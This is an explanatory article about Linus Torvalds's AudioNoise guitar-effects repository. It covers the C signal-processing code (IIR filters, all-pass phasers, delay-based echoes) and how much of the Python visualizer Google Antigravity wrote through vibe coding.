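# Linus Torvalds's AudioNoise and the part of it written with Google Antigravity

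## What is AudioNoise, and why did a hobby project make the news?

AudioNoise is a small collection of digital guitar-pedal effects that the programmer Linus Torvalds published on the code-hosting site GitHub in January 2026. The effects are in C, a language Torvalds has used for decades. The project also includes an AI-written visualizer, a Python program that draws audio samples (the numbers that make up digital sound) on screen. In the project's README, or introductory text file, titled *Another silly guitar-pedal-related repo*, Torvalds described the visualizer as "basically written by vibe-coding" with Google Antigravity, a code editor in which AI agents write and run programs on request. Vibe coding means having an AI write software from plain-language requests and judging it by whether it works, with little or no reading of the code.

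Torvalds began Linux in 1991, as a student in Helsinki. Linux is a kernel, the core of an operating system, which divides a computer's processor, memory and devices among programs. Most of the world's servers and all Android phones run on it, and Torvalds still leads its development. In 2005 he wrote Git, which records every change to a set of files so that many people can work on the same code. Each recorded change is called a commit and includes a message explaining it. A repository is a project's files together with their history.

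The code of AudioNoise would not have made the news by itself. Torvalds calls the effects toys, and Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Shares AudioNoise, a Personal Experiment in Audio DSP* attributes the attention to who wrote them. His name alone had been enough to get an earlier pedal project covered by Linux sites in October 2025. His remark about AI got AudioNoise covered by the general technology press and at least one daily newspaper as well, probably in part because he had given his opinion of vibe coding at a conference only two months before.

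### From soldering kits to software

Torvalds usually spends part of the Christmas holidays building LEGO, which he tends to get as a present for Christmas and for his birthday around the same time. Over the 2024–25 holidays he also built a number of guitar-pedal kits. A guitar pedal is a small box, connected between guitar and amplifier, that the player presses with a foot to switch on an effect such as distortion or echo. Torvalds explained in a postscript to *Linux 6.13-rc7* (Torvalds, 2025), a routine release announcement of 12 January 2025, that he does not play the guitar. He liked the kits as "LEGO for grown-ups with a soldering iron" because they were moderately complex and produced a device that does something.

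Torvalds had no use for the finished pedals, so he offered to buy and build one for a kernel developer picked at random from those who wrote in. A week later he named five winners in *Linux 6.13* (Torvalds, 2025), because he had ended up "panic-buying more kits" as the emails arrived. TechSpot reports that Bill Gates has also received one of Torvalds's pedals.

Around the start of October 2025, Torvalds published a repository called GuitarPedal for circuits he designed himself rather than built from a kit. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Tinkers with GuitarPedal* (Borisov, 2025) reported that he had published it the day before, and Linux Today listed the article on 2 October. *GuitarPedal*, which Torvalds describes as "Linus learns analog circuits", held schematics, some code and notes on op-amps and JFETs, two of the standard amplifying components in analog pedals.

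An analog pedal changes the guitar's signal directly, by passing the voltage through electronic components. A digital pedal measures the voltage tens of thousands of times a second, does arithmetic on the numbers and turns them back into a voltage. Torvalds moved to the digital kind on 23 November 2025, when he committed a rough board design to *GuitarPedal* (Torvalds, 2025). The design used two main chips. One was the RP2354A, a microcontroller (a small computer on a single chip) from Raspberry Pi, which he picked because it needs no external flash memory and has good documentation. The other was the TAC5112, an audio codec, which converts the voltage to numbers and back. He wrote that he chose it "not because I know what I'm doing" but because it looked fairly simple to use and could share the microcontroller's 3.3-volt supply. At that point he had wired nothing up and had no board layout.

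Less than seven weeks later, Torvalds reported in the AudioNoise README that the digital pedal "actually does work". But he had doubts about the knobs and was "growing to hate the clicky footswitch", so he archived the hardware design and continued with just the effects, simulating them on a computer. This was an easy step because a digital effect is arithmetic on a stream of numbers, and an ordinary computer can do the same arithmetic on a recording. He kept to simple filters and delay loops. He wanted to learn the basics of digital audio processing, just as he had used the pedal to learn about hardware.

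### January 2026

Torvalds explained why he put the project online in the message of the commit that added the README and the licence. Frontpage's copy of a discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News includes the text. He was pushing the code to GitHub "not because it needs to be public" but because he has a policy of using the internet as his backup, and because doing so makes it easier to keep several machines in sync. The habit is old, and a commenter in the same discussion quoted his joke that real men upload their important files to a public server and let the rest of the world mirror them.

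He chose version 2 of the GNU General Public License (GPLv2), which Linux also uses. The licence lets anyone use, change and share the code, but anyone who distributes a changed version must do so under the same terms and make the source code available.

The repository and its coverage appeared over about five days:

- About 9 January: Torvalds adds the README and the licence. A copy of the repository page saved on 12 January shows that commit as three days old. Arron R. (2026), in *Linus Torvalds Vibe Coding*, who checked the live repository in May for the blog of a company that sells AI coding tools, also gives the 9th as the date of creation.
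- 10 January: Varun Mohan (2026), who had come to Google from the AI coding start-up Windsurf, posts a link to the repository on X.
- 11 January: Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about language models, quotes the README's paragraph on vibe coding in full.
- 12 January: Kanchwala (2026), in *Linux Creator Linus Torvalds Turns to AI 'Vibe Coding' On AudioNoise Project*, covers it for the Free Press Journal, an Indian daily. Ars Technica publishes Axon's *Even Linus Torvalds is trying his hand at vibe coding* (2026). Arron R. puts the Ars Technica piece a day later, but a copy of the article carries the date of the 12th.
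- 13 January: The Register, a technology news site, runs a report, by Arron R.'s dating. Briefly's *Linus Torvalds tries vibe coding, world still intact somehow* reproduces part of it.

The age of the code is less certain than the age of the README. Torvalds's commit message suggests that he already had the project on his own machines and was copying it to GitHub. Axon and It's FOSS's *Even Linux Creator Linus Torvalds is Using AI to Code in 2026* both treat it as a holiday project, which would put the work in late December and early January. That fits the November board design, though neither article dates the first line of code.

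Mohan had a personal interest in Antigravity, since it grew out of the editor his old company made. His post begins "Here's the project for those who are interested", so he had probably been discussing it already. The repository soon drew other programmers. By 12 January it had nine open issues (reports and questions from readers) and five open pull requests (proposed changes to the code). Linuxiac counted 1,300 stars, GitHub's form of bookmark, within a few days.

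### What "vibe coding" means

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and a co-founder of OpenAI, coined the term in February 2025, eleven months before Torvalds used it. In a post on X that Willison (2025) reproduces, Karpathy described giving in to the vibes and being able to "forget that the code even exists". He spoke his requests aloud to an AI code editor and asked for even trivial changes, such as halving the padding on a sidebar, because he was too lazy to find the right line himself. He accepted every change without reading the diffs, which list the lines an edit adds and removes. He pasted error messages back in with no comment, and usually that fixed the problem. When it did not, he worked around the bug or asked for random changes until it went away. The code grew beyond what he could follow without a long read, but he thought the approach "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects".

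Karpathy is an expert programmer, so lack of skill cannot be what defines vibe coding. He gave up reading the code. The software-engineering author Martin Fowler takes the same view in *Vibe Coding* (2026), where he treats the phrase about forgetting the code as the key to the idea. He notes that many programmers now have an AI write every line but still review the code and care about its structure, which he calls agentic programming. He concedes that many people use "vibe coding" for both.

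Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the Redis database and blogs as antirez, gave a narrower definition of vibe coding on 31 January 2026, three weeks after AudioNoise appeared. He described it as generating software "without being part of the process at all". The user describes what they want in very general terms, the model produces whatever design comes up first, and the user at most reports that something does not work. If a person supplies the design and keeps steering, Sanfilippo calls the activity automatic programming and regards the result as that person's own code. Taken literally, his definition of vibe coding would exclude some of Karpathy's examples, since someone who specifies the padding on a sidebar is taking part. Later in the same post, however, he describes vibe coding more loosely as producing software "without much understanding of what is going on", which is close to Karpathy's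 meaning.

The two definitions may classify AudioNoise's visualizer differently. Torvalds started it himself, copying from what he found on Google, before he handed the job to Antigravity. That earlier work is irrelevant under Karpathy's definition, where the vibe coding label depends on whether Torvalds read the code the AI then wrote. He may have been too involved to meet Sanfilippo's strict definition, because he already had a half-made program and a definite idea of what it should draw.

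AI-assisted programming covers any use of an AI to write or debug code, including cases where a person directs the work, reads the result and tests it. Vibe coding is the form of it in which the person does not read the code. Fowler warns that it can produce security holes, tangled code that is hard even for an AI to change later, and errors that the user never notices. He would therefore keep it for disposable software used only by its author or by a small group who understand the risks. A hobbyist's viewing tool fits that description well.

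### Google Antigravity in January 2026

Google released Antigravity on 18 November 2025, the same day as its Gemini 3 model, so the editor was less than eight weeks old when AudioNoise appeared. It was a desktop application for Windows, macOS and Linux, and Google (2025) offered it to individuals as a free public preview. Antigravity is separate from the language model that writes the code. At launch, users could choose Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 or OpenAI's GPT-OSS. According to Fortune (2025), users reported usage limits that reset every five hours. In December, Google moved free users to a weekly limit and added another model, Gemini 3 Flash. Torvalds did not name the model he used. It's FOSS guessed that it was Gemini, the default, which seems likely.

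The editor derives from Windsurf, the product of Mohan's start-up. OpenAI had agreed to buy the start-up, but the deal collapsed in July 2025. Google then paid about $2.4 billion for licensing rights and some of the start-up's staff, according to Bloomberg's *Google Is Said to Pay $2.4 Billion for Windsurf Assets, Talent* (2025). The licence was non-exclusive and Google took no stake in the company, as Cai, Hu and Lamba reported in *Google hires Windsurf execs in $2.4 billion deal*. Mohan and his co-founder Douglas Chen joined Google DeepMind, and Antigravity came out four months later.

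Google did not say in its announcement what code Antigravity was based on, but some outside programmers who examined the application found references to Cascade, Windsurf's agent system. It's FOSS describes Antigravity as a fork, or modified copy, of Windsurf, which is itself a fork of Microsoft's editor VS Code. Gergely (2026), in *Antigravity 2.0 takes 'IDE' out of its new IDE*, calls the original release "pretty much a clone of Windsurf". Since May 2026 Google has offered Antigravity as two products. A separate application for managing agents took the name Antigravity 2.0, and the editor, which is the kind of tool Torvalds used, became the Antigravity IDE.

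In January 2026 both were still one program with two main views. The editor view resembled an ordinary code editor, with AI completions as the user typed. The manager view was a dashboard for starting several agents and watching their progress. A Chrome extension also let an agent open and test the web pages it was building. Willison (2025), in *Google Antigravity*, counts the extension as a third working surface.

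The user began with a request in plain language. The agent drew up a task list and a plan, edited the files, started the program from the terminal and checked how it behaved. It also produced screenshots, browser recordings and a closing walkthrough of what it had done. Google calls all of these, including the task list and plan, Artifacts. The user could comment on an Artifact, and the agent would take the comment into account without stopping. But when Willison asked for help adding Gemini 3 support to one of his plugins on launch day, he got a sensible start and then an error message saying the model provider was overloaded.

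Google presents Artifacts as a way to verify an agent's work at a glance, without scrolling through a log of its actions. A user who wanted a small program with visual output, such as a waveform display, could get a finished tool this way without ever looking at the code. But Antigravity also has an editor view that shows all the code, so it can also be used for careful AI-assisted programming. Torvalds's use of Antigravity therefore doesn't show how much of the Python he read.

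## How do the audio effects in AudioNoise work?

Each effect in AudioNoise is a short C function that takes in one sample of the guitar's sound and returns one altered sample. Torvalds states the rule in *AudioNoise* as "single sample in, single sample out with no latency". An effect can use earlier samples, but it can't wait for later ones. Torvalds built the effects from two tools that follow this rule: filters, which store a few recent samples, and delay loops, which store thousands.

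### Why one sample at a time?

Digital audio often runs at 48,000 samples a second, so a new sample arrives about every 0.02 milliseconds. A function that uses only the current and past samples can return its result before the next one arrives. A method that works on blocks of 1,024 samples has to collect a whole block first, which takes 21.3 ms at this rate. Sound travels about seven metres through air in that time, so the player would hear the guitar as if the amplifier were that far away.

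The rule excludes methods based on the Fourier transform, which measures how much of each frequency a stretch of sound contains. Programs usually compute it with the fast Fourier transform (FFT) algorithm. A single sample is one number and has no frequency, so the transform needs a block of samples, and a shorter block separates frequencies less finely. A block of 1,024 samples at 48 kHz gives a frequency spacing of about 47 Hz, which is too coarse to separate a guitar's lowest note, at 82 Hz, from the next note up, 5 Hz higher. Cutting the block to 64 samples would reduce the wait to 1.3 ms but widen the spacing to 750 Hz.

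Torvalds therefore ruled out "fancy FFT-based vocoders" (a vocoder splits sound into frequency bands and rebuilds it, as in robot-voice effects). He has kept to this since, and in September 2026 he described the pitch shifter in GuitarPedal as "not the clever FFT kind". The pitch shifter plays back a delay loop faster or slower than real time.

"No latency" applies to the effects, not to the hardware around them. The pedal's codec adds its own delay, but Torvalds was happy that the signal passed through it in less than a millisecond. A 21 ms block would have lost that advantage. Latency hardly matters when a computer processes a recording, because the whole sound is already in a file. The rule makes most sense if Torvalds wanted effects that could go back into a pedal, and they did go back into one. In a later commit to GuitarPedal, Torvalds noted that the same files had been in AudioNoise.

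The pedal's main loop, as Torvalds had committed it in mid-2026, follows this rule. Each pass fetches one sample from the codec, runs it through the effects in turn and sends the result out. If the output queue is already empty by then, the program counts a dropped sample. It checks for changed knob settings only once every 200 samples, without holding back any sound.

### Filters that remember their own output

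A filter changes some frequencies more than others. The simplest kind that AudioNoise's approach allows computes each output from the new input and the previous output:

y[n] = (1 − c)·x[n] + c·y[n−1]

Here x[n] is the current input sample, y[n] the current output and y[n−1] the output one sample earlier. Engineers call this a difference equation. If c is 0.9 and the input jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there, the output goes 0.1, 0.19, 0.271, 0.344 and so on, approaching 1. The equation keeps slow changes and smooths out fast ones, so it is a low-pass filter, which dulls the treble. At 48 kHz, c = 0.9 starts to cut noticeably at about 800 Hz. An analog circuit does the same with a resistor and a capacitor (an RC network), because the capacitor takes time to charge.

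If the input is instead a single 1 followed by zeros, the output is 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on. In exact arithmetic it never reaches zero, because each output includes a fraction of the previous one. This endless response to a single spike, or impulse, is why the filter is called an infinite impulse response (IIR) filter.

Most of the filters in the surviving code look back two samples instead of one:

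y[n] = b₀·x[n] + b₁·x[n−1] + b₂·x[n−2] − a₁·y[n−1] − a₂·y[n−2]

Torvalds implements this equation as one line of C in GuitarPedal. Depending on the five coefficients, the same line can act as a low-pass filter, a high-pass filter (which removes bass) or a notch filter (which removes a narrow band). It takes five multiplications and four additions per sample, which a small microcontroller can do many times over in 0.02 ms.

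### The all-pass filter

An all-pass filter leaves every frequency at its original loudness and changes only its timing. UC San Diego's notes on synthesis describe it as a building block for phasing, flanging and chorus effects. The first-order version, which remembers one input and one output, is:

y[n] = a·x[n] + x[n−1] − a·y[n−1]

The coefficients 1 and a appear on the output side in the opposite order from the input side, so the feedback term exactly cancels any change the input terms make to a frequency's loudness, and only a shift in phase remains. Phase is the position within a wave's cycle, with 360 degrees to a full cycle. The filter delays the lowest frequencies by almost 0 degrees and the highest by almost 180. It delays one frequency in between, called the corner frequency, by exactly 90 degrees.

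The value of a sets the corner. The conversion in DSPRelated's *Phasing with First-Order Allpass Filters*, an online textbook chapter, leads to

a = (t − 1) / (t + 1), where t = tan(π × corner frequency / sample rate)

For a 1 kHz corner at a 48 kHz sample rate, t is about 0.0655 and a is about −0.877. The equation is easy to check with a corner of 12 kHz, a quarter of the sample rate. There t = 1 and a = 0, so the equation reduces to y[n] = x[n−1], a delay of one sample. A 12 kHz wave has four samples per cycle, so a one-sample delay shifts it by the expected 90 degrees.

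In an analog phaser, an RC network in each stage produces the phase shift. Torvalds explained that his phaser imitates that network with a digital all-pass filter, "not by doing anything actually clever". The imitation is close. Even at the low rate of 20,000 samples a second in the textbook's example, the phase curves of the analog and digital chains visibly differ only above 9 kHz.

### How a phaser makes notches

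An all-pass filter on its own hardly changes what a listener hears, because the ear mostly notices changes in loudness and usually misses changes in phase, according to Sound on Sound, a recording magazine. A phaser makes the shift audible by adding the shifted sound to the original, or dry, sound. At frequencies where the total shift is 180 degrees, one wave rises as the other falls and the two cancel. At 360 degrees they line up again, and at 540 degrees (360 plus 180) they cancel again.

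Consider four all-pass stages in a row, all with a 1 kHz corner, mixed equally with the dry sound. These settings are an illustration, although the number of stages is realistic: *Phase Shifting*, an introduction to the effect, notes that the MXR Phase 90 pedal has four. Each stage shifts a frequency f by 2 × arctan(f / 1,000 Hz), by the formula in DSPRelated's *Classic Analog Phase Shifters*. (The textbook starts from 180 degrees because its analog stages also flip the signal, but four flips cancel out.)

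| Frequency | Shift per stage | Total shift | Loudness after mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Hz | 11° | 46° | about 92% of full |
| 414 Hz | 45° | 180° | none |
| 1,000 Hz | 90° | 360° | full |
| 2,414 Hz | 135° | 540° | none |

This produces two narrow gaps in the sound, called notches, near 414 Hz and 2.4 kHz. Converting the circuit to digital form slightly squeezes the highest frequencies, which moves the upper notch to about 2,398 Hz at a 48 kHz sample rate. Each further notch needs two more first-order stages, because each stage can shift the phase by at most 180 degrees.

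The stages can have different corner frequencies. The textbook's example uses 100, 200, 400 and 800 Hz, which puts the first notch near 100 Hz and, by the same formula, the second a little above 800 Hz. Second-order all-pass filters, which store two past inputs and two past outputs, give the designer more control. Each can shift a frequency by up to 360 degrees, so it can produce a notch by itself, close to its centre frequency. A phaser on a McGill University course page uses four of them, centred on 300, 800, 1,000 and 4,000 Hz.

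A phaser gets its swirling sound by moving the notches, usually with a low-frequency oscillator (LFO), a wave too slow to hear. Fixed notches only colour the sound. In a version of the LFO code from GuitarPedal, Torvalds made the LFO from a 32-bit counter. The program adds a fixed step to the counter at every sample, and the counter wraps round to zero after about 4.3 billion. A bigger step makes a faster wave. The program uses the two highest bits to determine which quarter of the cycle it is in, so it can turn the count into a triangle or sine wave.

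The August 2026 version of Torvalds's phaser multiplies its centre frequency by a power of two whose exponent follows a triangle wave. This makes the sweep sound even, because listeners hear each doubling of frequency as an equal step. The default centre is 1,000 Hz and the swing is half an octave each way, so the frequency moves between about 707 and 1,414 Hz. One sweep up and down takes 270 ms. If the four-stage example above had the same sweep, its lower notch would move between roughly 290 and 590 Hz and its upper notch between 1.7 and 3.4 kHz.

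Unlike the four-stage example, Torvalds's phaser calls a second-order all-pass routine three times. The coefficients follow the reversed pattern that *Physical Audio Signal Processing* (Smith, 2010) gives for such filters. The phaser also feeds some of the output back into the input, which strengthens the peaks between the notches. Its notches therefore fall at different frequencies from those in the example. This describes the August code, and Torvalds may have changed the details since January. The structure probably predates August, since a JavaScript port from about April 2026 has nearly the same function.

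### Echoes and other delay loops

An echo needs a longer memory than a filter. The textbook form is

y[n] = x[n] + g·y[n−D]

where D is the delay in samples and g sets how much of each repeat comes back. For an echo after 250 ms at 48 kHz, D is 0.25 × 48,000 = 12,000. If g is 0.5, a single loud click returns at half its height after 250 ms, at a quarter after 500 ms and at an eighth after 750 ms. After ten repeats, or 2.5 seconds, it is below a thousandth of the original. With g at 1 the repeats would never fade, and above 1 they would grow until something limited them. These values too are illustrative.

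This is also an IIR filter, with a very long look-back. It also follows the no-latency rule, because the dry sound x[n] comes out immediately and only the repeats are delayed. Torvalds explained in the README that a sample may sit in a delay loop for later, but that the loop is "not doing any real processing".

The JavaScript port is the best evidence for how the echo worked in practice. *I Ported a C Audio Effects Engine to JavaScript*, by the port's developer, monkeymore studio, does not name the C program, but the phaser matches Torvalds's almost line for line. The port's delay memory holds 65,536 samples, about 1.37 seconds at 48 kHz. The program writes each new sample into the next slot and returns to the first slot after the last. To play an echo, it reads the slot D places back, where D is the delay in samples.

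The port's echo differs from the textbook equation in its first repeat. The program outputs the average of the dry sound and the delayed sound, and applies the feedback setting only to what it stores for the next repeat. So the first repeat of a quiet sound is about as loud as the original, and the repeats start to fade from the second one. A limiter keeps the stored value from growing out of control when the feedback is high.

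A flanger uses the same kind of memory with a delay of a few milliseconds, too short to hear as an echo. Mixing a sound equally with a copy delayed by 2 ms cancels 250 Hz, 750 Hz, 1,250 Hz and so on, because the delay is an odd number of half cycles at those frequencies. An LFO lengthens and shortens the delay, which moves all the cancelled frequencies together and makes a sweeping sound like a passing jet. The delay is seldom a whole number of samples, so the program reads two neighbouring samples and interpolates between them. In the GuitarPedal version, Torvalds credits the flanger to DaisySP, an open-source audio library.

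An echo can also have a filter inside its loop. By August 2026 Torvalds had adapted another programmer's model of a 1960s-style tape echo for the pedal. The January README doesn't mention any effect this elaborate. The tape echo removes a little treble on each pass, so the repeats grow duller as well as quieter. Its default delay is 375 ms, or 18,000 samples at 48 kHz.

### The effects present in January 2026

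Torvalds's README mentions an echo and a phaser, and Linuxiac listed "delays, filters, and phasers" within days of the release. Only these effects can be confidently dated to January. The flanger probably dates from then too, since it needs little beyond the echo's delay loop and a low-frequency oscillator.

The port gives a fuller list of ten effects, but it dates from about three months later. Other programmers had proposed changes within days of the release, so some of the ten may be later additions or other people's work.

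| Effect in the port | How it works |
|---|---|
| Echo | Repeats the sound from a delay loop |
| Flanger | Mixes in a copy with a short, moving delay |
| Phaser | Mixes in a copy that has passed through all-pass filters |
| Distortion | Amplifies the sound up to 50 times, flattens the peaks, then adjusts the tone |
| Tube | Bends the wave along a simple curve to suggest a valve amplifier |
| AM | Generates a tone that gets louder and softer |
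| FM | Generates a tone that rises and falls in pitch |
| Growling bass | Adds overtones and a note an octave below |
| PLL (phase-locked loop) | Estimates the pitch and plays a matching tone two octaves higher |
| Discontinuous | Fades between two moving positions in a delay loop |

The AM and FM functions each accept an input sample from the guitar but never use it, so they look more like experiments or test signals than pedal effects. "Discontinuous" may be an early form of the pitch shifter that Torvalds described in September, which also crossfades between two positions in a delay loop. GuitarPedal had seventeen effects by then.

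Torvalds was modest about his toy effects in January. He called himself a newbie and separated his filters from the "fancy AI 'emulate a cab' kind" found in modern pedals and amplifiers. A cab is a speaker cabinet, and some products imitate one with a neural network trained on recordings of real equipment. AudioNoise's effects used no AI of that sort when they ran; the AI in the story wrote a separate viewing tool. (GuitarPedal later gained a cabinet model, but a physical one that treats the speaker cone as a moving mass.)

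The code fits the project's description of itself. First-order filters, all-pass phasers and feedback echoes are textbook material, though easy to get slightly wrong, and Torvalds borrowed where he could.

### What a visualizer adds

A mistake in a filter rarely stops the program. If a programmer types a plus instead of the minus in the all-pass equation with the 1 kHz corner, the code still compiles and produces sound, but the filter cuts the lowest frequencies to about a fifteenth of their strength and boosts the highest about fifteenfold. A beginner hearing this might take it for an odd-sounding effect. In a plot of the samples, the low notes would be visibly smaller in the output than in the input.

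The usual way to test an effect is to send in one spike followed by silence and plot the response. For the textbook echo, the plot should show spikes exactly 12,000 samples apart, each half as tall as the last. If the delay is wrong, the spacing will be wrong, and if there is too much feedback, the spikes will grow. A sudden vertical step in a smooth wave usually means a click, which can happen when an effect jumps to a different place in its delay loop. Flat tops mean the sound has hit the largest number the format can hold. Without protection, a value past that limit can wrap round from the highest positive number to the lowest negative one, which makes a harsh crackle. The port includes a check for this wrapping.

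Looking at samples has limits too. A notch at 414 Hz is nearly invisible in the waveform of a full chord, so the programmer would have to send in a pure 414 Hz tone and watch it shrink. A 20 Hz filter and a 30 Hz filter would also look much alike on a waveform display, so an error of that size has to be measured. A comment by Torvalds in the August code records that a filter set to 20 Hz was actually at 30.7 Hz, while one set to 60 Hz was at 63.6 Hz. The program looked up cosines in a table of 256 entries and used straight lines to estimate the values between them, which is least accurate at the lowest frequencies. The port has a table of the same size, so the flaw may date back to AudioNoise.

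## How much of AudioNoise did the AI write?

Google Antigravity wrote most of the AudioNoise visualizer and probably none of the audio effects. The visualizer is in Python, which made up about 38% of the repository's code when Arron R. checked it in May 2026. If Torvalds wrote all of the C, that is roughly the most the AI could have written. He probably did write all of it, but several outlets reported this as fact even though he had not said so in the README.

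### The README, phrase by phrase

Torvalds describes the AI's part in three sentences at the end of the README. The first covers only "the python visualizer tool", which he calls "basically written by vibe-coding". "Basically" suggests that the AI wrote nearly all of the tool, though Torvalds may have typed or copied some lines himself.

In the second sentence he gives his reason, which is that he knows more about analog filters than about Python, and he adds that this is "not saying much". He had been building analog pedals for about a year, so he was rating his Python very low, probably out of modesty. Someone who has written C for decades can usually follow a short Python script, because loops, functions and arithmetic work much the same way in both languages. He more likely didn't know details such as which plotting library to use and what its functions are called.

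In the third sentence, Torvalds says the work began as his "typical" routine, which he calls "google and do the monkey-see-monkey-do" programming. He would search for an example that did something similar, copy it and change it until it worked. TechSpot remarks that most programmers will recognise the habit. With this routine, much of the Python would have come from other people's examples even without an AI.

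Then, he writes, he "cut out the middle-man -- me". Torvalds used to take code from search results and put it in the file himself, whereas Antigravity's agents edit the file directly. The joke is about who found and typed the code. Torvalds still had to decide what the program should draw and whether the result was good enough, and he may or may not have looked at the code while doing so.

Torvalds ends by saying that he "just used Google Antigravity to do the audio sample visualizer". "Do" could mean anything from tidying up his first attempt to replacing all of it.

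Torvalds doesn't name the model or say how many requests he made, how long the work took or whether he edited the code afterwards. Masiero, in *Linus Torvalds becomes a Python Vibe Coder*, an article for the German technology site Heise, nevertheless wrote that Torvalds found so little to criticise in the AI's code that he adopted it without changes. TechSpot wrote only that his comments "suggest" he felt no need to rewrite it by hand, which is a reasonable guess. Supporting Masiero's stronger claim would require comparing the agent's output with the file Torvalds committed.

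### The branch named "antigravity"

The commit history shows the order of events. Torvalds made a first version of the visualizer with the help of ordinary web searches. Antigravity's changes went into a branch he named "antigravity", a parallel line of work kept separate from the main version. He merged it on 7 January 2026, and Arron R. gives the merge commit as 93a72563. Torvalds added the README about two days later, so the AI's version was already in the project when he wrote about it.

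If the agent's code had been bad, Torvalds could have deleted the branch and kept his own version. But programmers who use Git make branches all the time, so the branch alone is not a sign that he expected trouble.

Arron R. calls the merge the "canonical landing point" for the visualizer. This is true of the AI's version, but Torvalds already had a visualizer of some kind. That would have made the agent's job easier, because it could read the existing script to find out how the samples were stored and roughly what Torvalds wanted to see.

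AllMind's *Linus Torvalds now vibe codes with Google Antigravity*, a news summary written for investors, says that Torvalds found the AI's output "more effective than manual coding". It does not quote him, and he makes no such comparison in the README. If he did say it, he probably meant only that the AI did better than he did by copying Python examples from the web, which would have been much easier to beat than the work of an experienced Python programmer.

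Git attaches a name and email address to each commit, and these are the same whether the person wrote the code, pasted it or had an AI produce it. But the antigravity branch separates the two stages of the work, so the AI's share can be estimated with git blame, which lists the commit that last changed each line in a file. Lines that date from the branch are probably the AI's, and older lines come from Torvalds's first version. The count would be rough, because Git would by default attribute an old line to the newer commit even if the agent only changed its indentation, and any line Torvalds fixed on the branch himself would look like the agent's work.

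### Did Torvalds write the C himself?

The press mostly assumed that Torvalds wrote the C code by hand. In a ZDNet article excerpted on Slashdot, Steven Vaughan-Nichols wrote that Torvalds "hand-coded the C components". It's FOSS wrote that he coded the C part on his own, and Arron R. said he hand-wrote it. None of them supports this with a statement from Torvalds. In the README, he explains what the effects do and calls himself a newbie, but he does not discuss how he wrote them.

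The belief that Torvalds wrote the C code himself is an inference, though a fairly strong one. He begins the paragraph on vibe coding with "Also note", as if he were pointing out an exception. He openly credited an AI with one part of the project, so he had little reason to hide its role in the rest. He explained that he used it because he doesn't know Python well, which does not apply to C. He also wrote that the main goal was to learn the basics of digital audio processing, and he would have learned less if an agent had written the filters for him.

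This does not rule out smaller kinds of help, such as asking a chatbot to explain a formula. "On his own" is also a stronger claim than "without AI", since the phaser and the echo follow textbook designs and Torvalds credited the flanger in GuitarPedal to an open-source library. The evidence supports at most that he wrote or adapted the C without having an AI generate it.

Arron R. argues that Torvalds divided the work by competence, keeping the half of the project that he understood well enough to maintain. A commenter in Frontpage's copy of the Hacker News discussion similarly argues that Torvalds used the AI where he lacked knowledge and experience. This fits the choice of languages, since Torvalds knew C far better than Python. But he was also new to audio work, writing that he had never "done any of this before", and he still kept the filters for himself. He seems to have done so because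 he wanted to know how filters work, and he probably had no such curiosity about Python plotting.

### Measuring the share

Arron R. found about 58% C and 38% Python in the live repository on 13 May 2026. The other 4% was presumably build files and the like. In January, Masiero had put C at about half of the code, and TechSpot had called the project "primarily" C. Both descriptions are consistent with 58%, though the January split may have differed by a few points, because Torvalds could have added code in either language over the next four months.

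The percentages look like the language figures that GitHub displays beside a repository. GitHub calculates these from file sizes in bytes, so a long line counts for more than a short one, and it leaves out documentation such as the README. By that measure, AudioNoise had about three bytes of C for every two of Python.

If the AI wrote all of the Python, it wrote 38% of the code. If a quarter of the Python came from Torvalds's first version, the AI's share was about 29%, and if half did, it was 19%. The phrase "basically written" suggests a share near the top of this range. The share could exceed 38% only if the AI also wrote some of the C or the small remainder.

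The AI contributed much less to the project's purpose. The audio effects are written in C and would sound exactly the same without the visualizer. Linuxiac reflected this balance accurately when it described a set of small effects in C "alongside a Python visualizer".

The two measures differ so much partly because an audio filter needs much less code than a program that draws samples. The core of a second-order filter is a single line of C, but a beginner may need an evening to get the signs and coefficients right. A typical program for drawing samples has to read a file, turn its bytes into numbers, open a window, scale the axes and respond to the mouse. Each of these steps takes several lines but few are difficult, so such a program can make up much of a project's code without requiring much of the thinking.

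The Hacker News commenter compares Torvalds to a start-up that builds its core product itself and uses off-the-shelf libraries for the uninteresting parts. The comparison describes his priorities fairly, but it makes the AI's code sound safer than it was. A popular library has many users who find and report its bugs, whereas the visualizer started with one user, who said he was weak in the language.

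### What could go wrong in a viewing tool?

A faulty picture from the visualizer can hide a mistake in the C code or suggest one that isn't there. Arron R.'s claim that getting the visualizer wrong does "exactly zero" harm is therefore not quite true for a beginner who uses the pictures to check whether a filter works, though it is true for anyone who only wants to hear the effects.

Suppose that a visualizer has to fit ten seconds of sound into a window 1,920 pixels wide. At 48,000 samples a second that is 480,000 samples, or 250 for each pixel. A careless program might draw every 250th sample and skip the rest, with these results:

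- A click that lasts one sample has a 1 in 250 chance of appearing on screen.
- A steady 192 Hz tone repeats exactly every 250 samples, so the program catches it at the same point in every cycle and draws a flat line.
- A guitar's open G string, at 196 Hz, looks like a slow wave of 4 Hz.

A better program finds the highest and lowest samples in each group of 250 and draws a vertical line between them, so the waveform always shows the click and the true height of the tone.

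This example is invented, and the AudioNoise visualizer may well handle the problem properly, but it shows what a person can miss by not reading the code. Both programs run without an error message and draw something that looks like sound. Reading the code would show which method it used. Without reading it, a person would have to think of testing the program with a known signal, such as a 192 Hz tone. In a hobby project, missing the problem might mean only a confusing evening, so vibe coding is a sensible choice there.

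A second commenter in Frontpage's copy of the discussion did look at the script, and complained that it had no tests, type hints or doc strings, "just pure vibes". Tests are small programs that check whether the code gives the right answers. Type hints specify what kind of value each variable should hold, so a tool such as mypy can find mismatches before the program runs. Doc strings are short descriptions of what each function does.

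Another commenter replied that AI tools such as Codex and Claude normally write type hints and doc strings, and readily add tests for every change. If so, their absence here doesn't suggest that AI wrote the code, and may even suggest that a person did. But an agent editing an existing file often keeps its style, so the bare style could come from Torvalds's first version. He may also have asked for something simple. The lack of type hints, doc strings and tests is consistent with a tool that he meant to use himself and did not expect others to maintain.

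### Does the visualizer count as vibe coding?

The part written with Antigravity probably counts as vibe coding under Karpathy's definition, which depends on not reading the code. Steering the AI and correcting its mistakes does not disqualify a program, since Karpathy himself kept asking for changes and pasting in error messages. Torvalds was still vibe coding if he saw something wrong in the program's window and asked for different behaviour, but if he read a function, found the fault and told the agent how to rewrite it, he was doing the more careful kind of AI-assisted programming.

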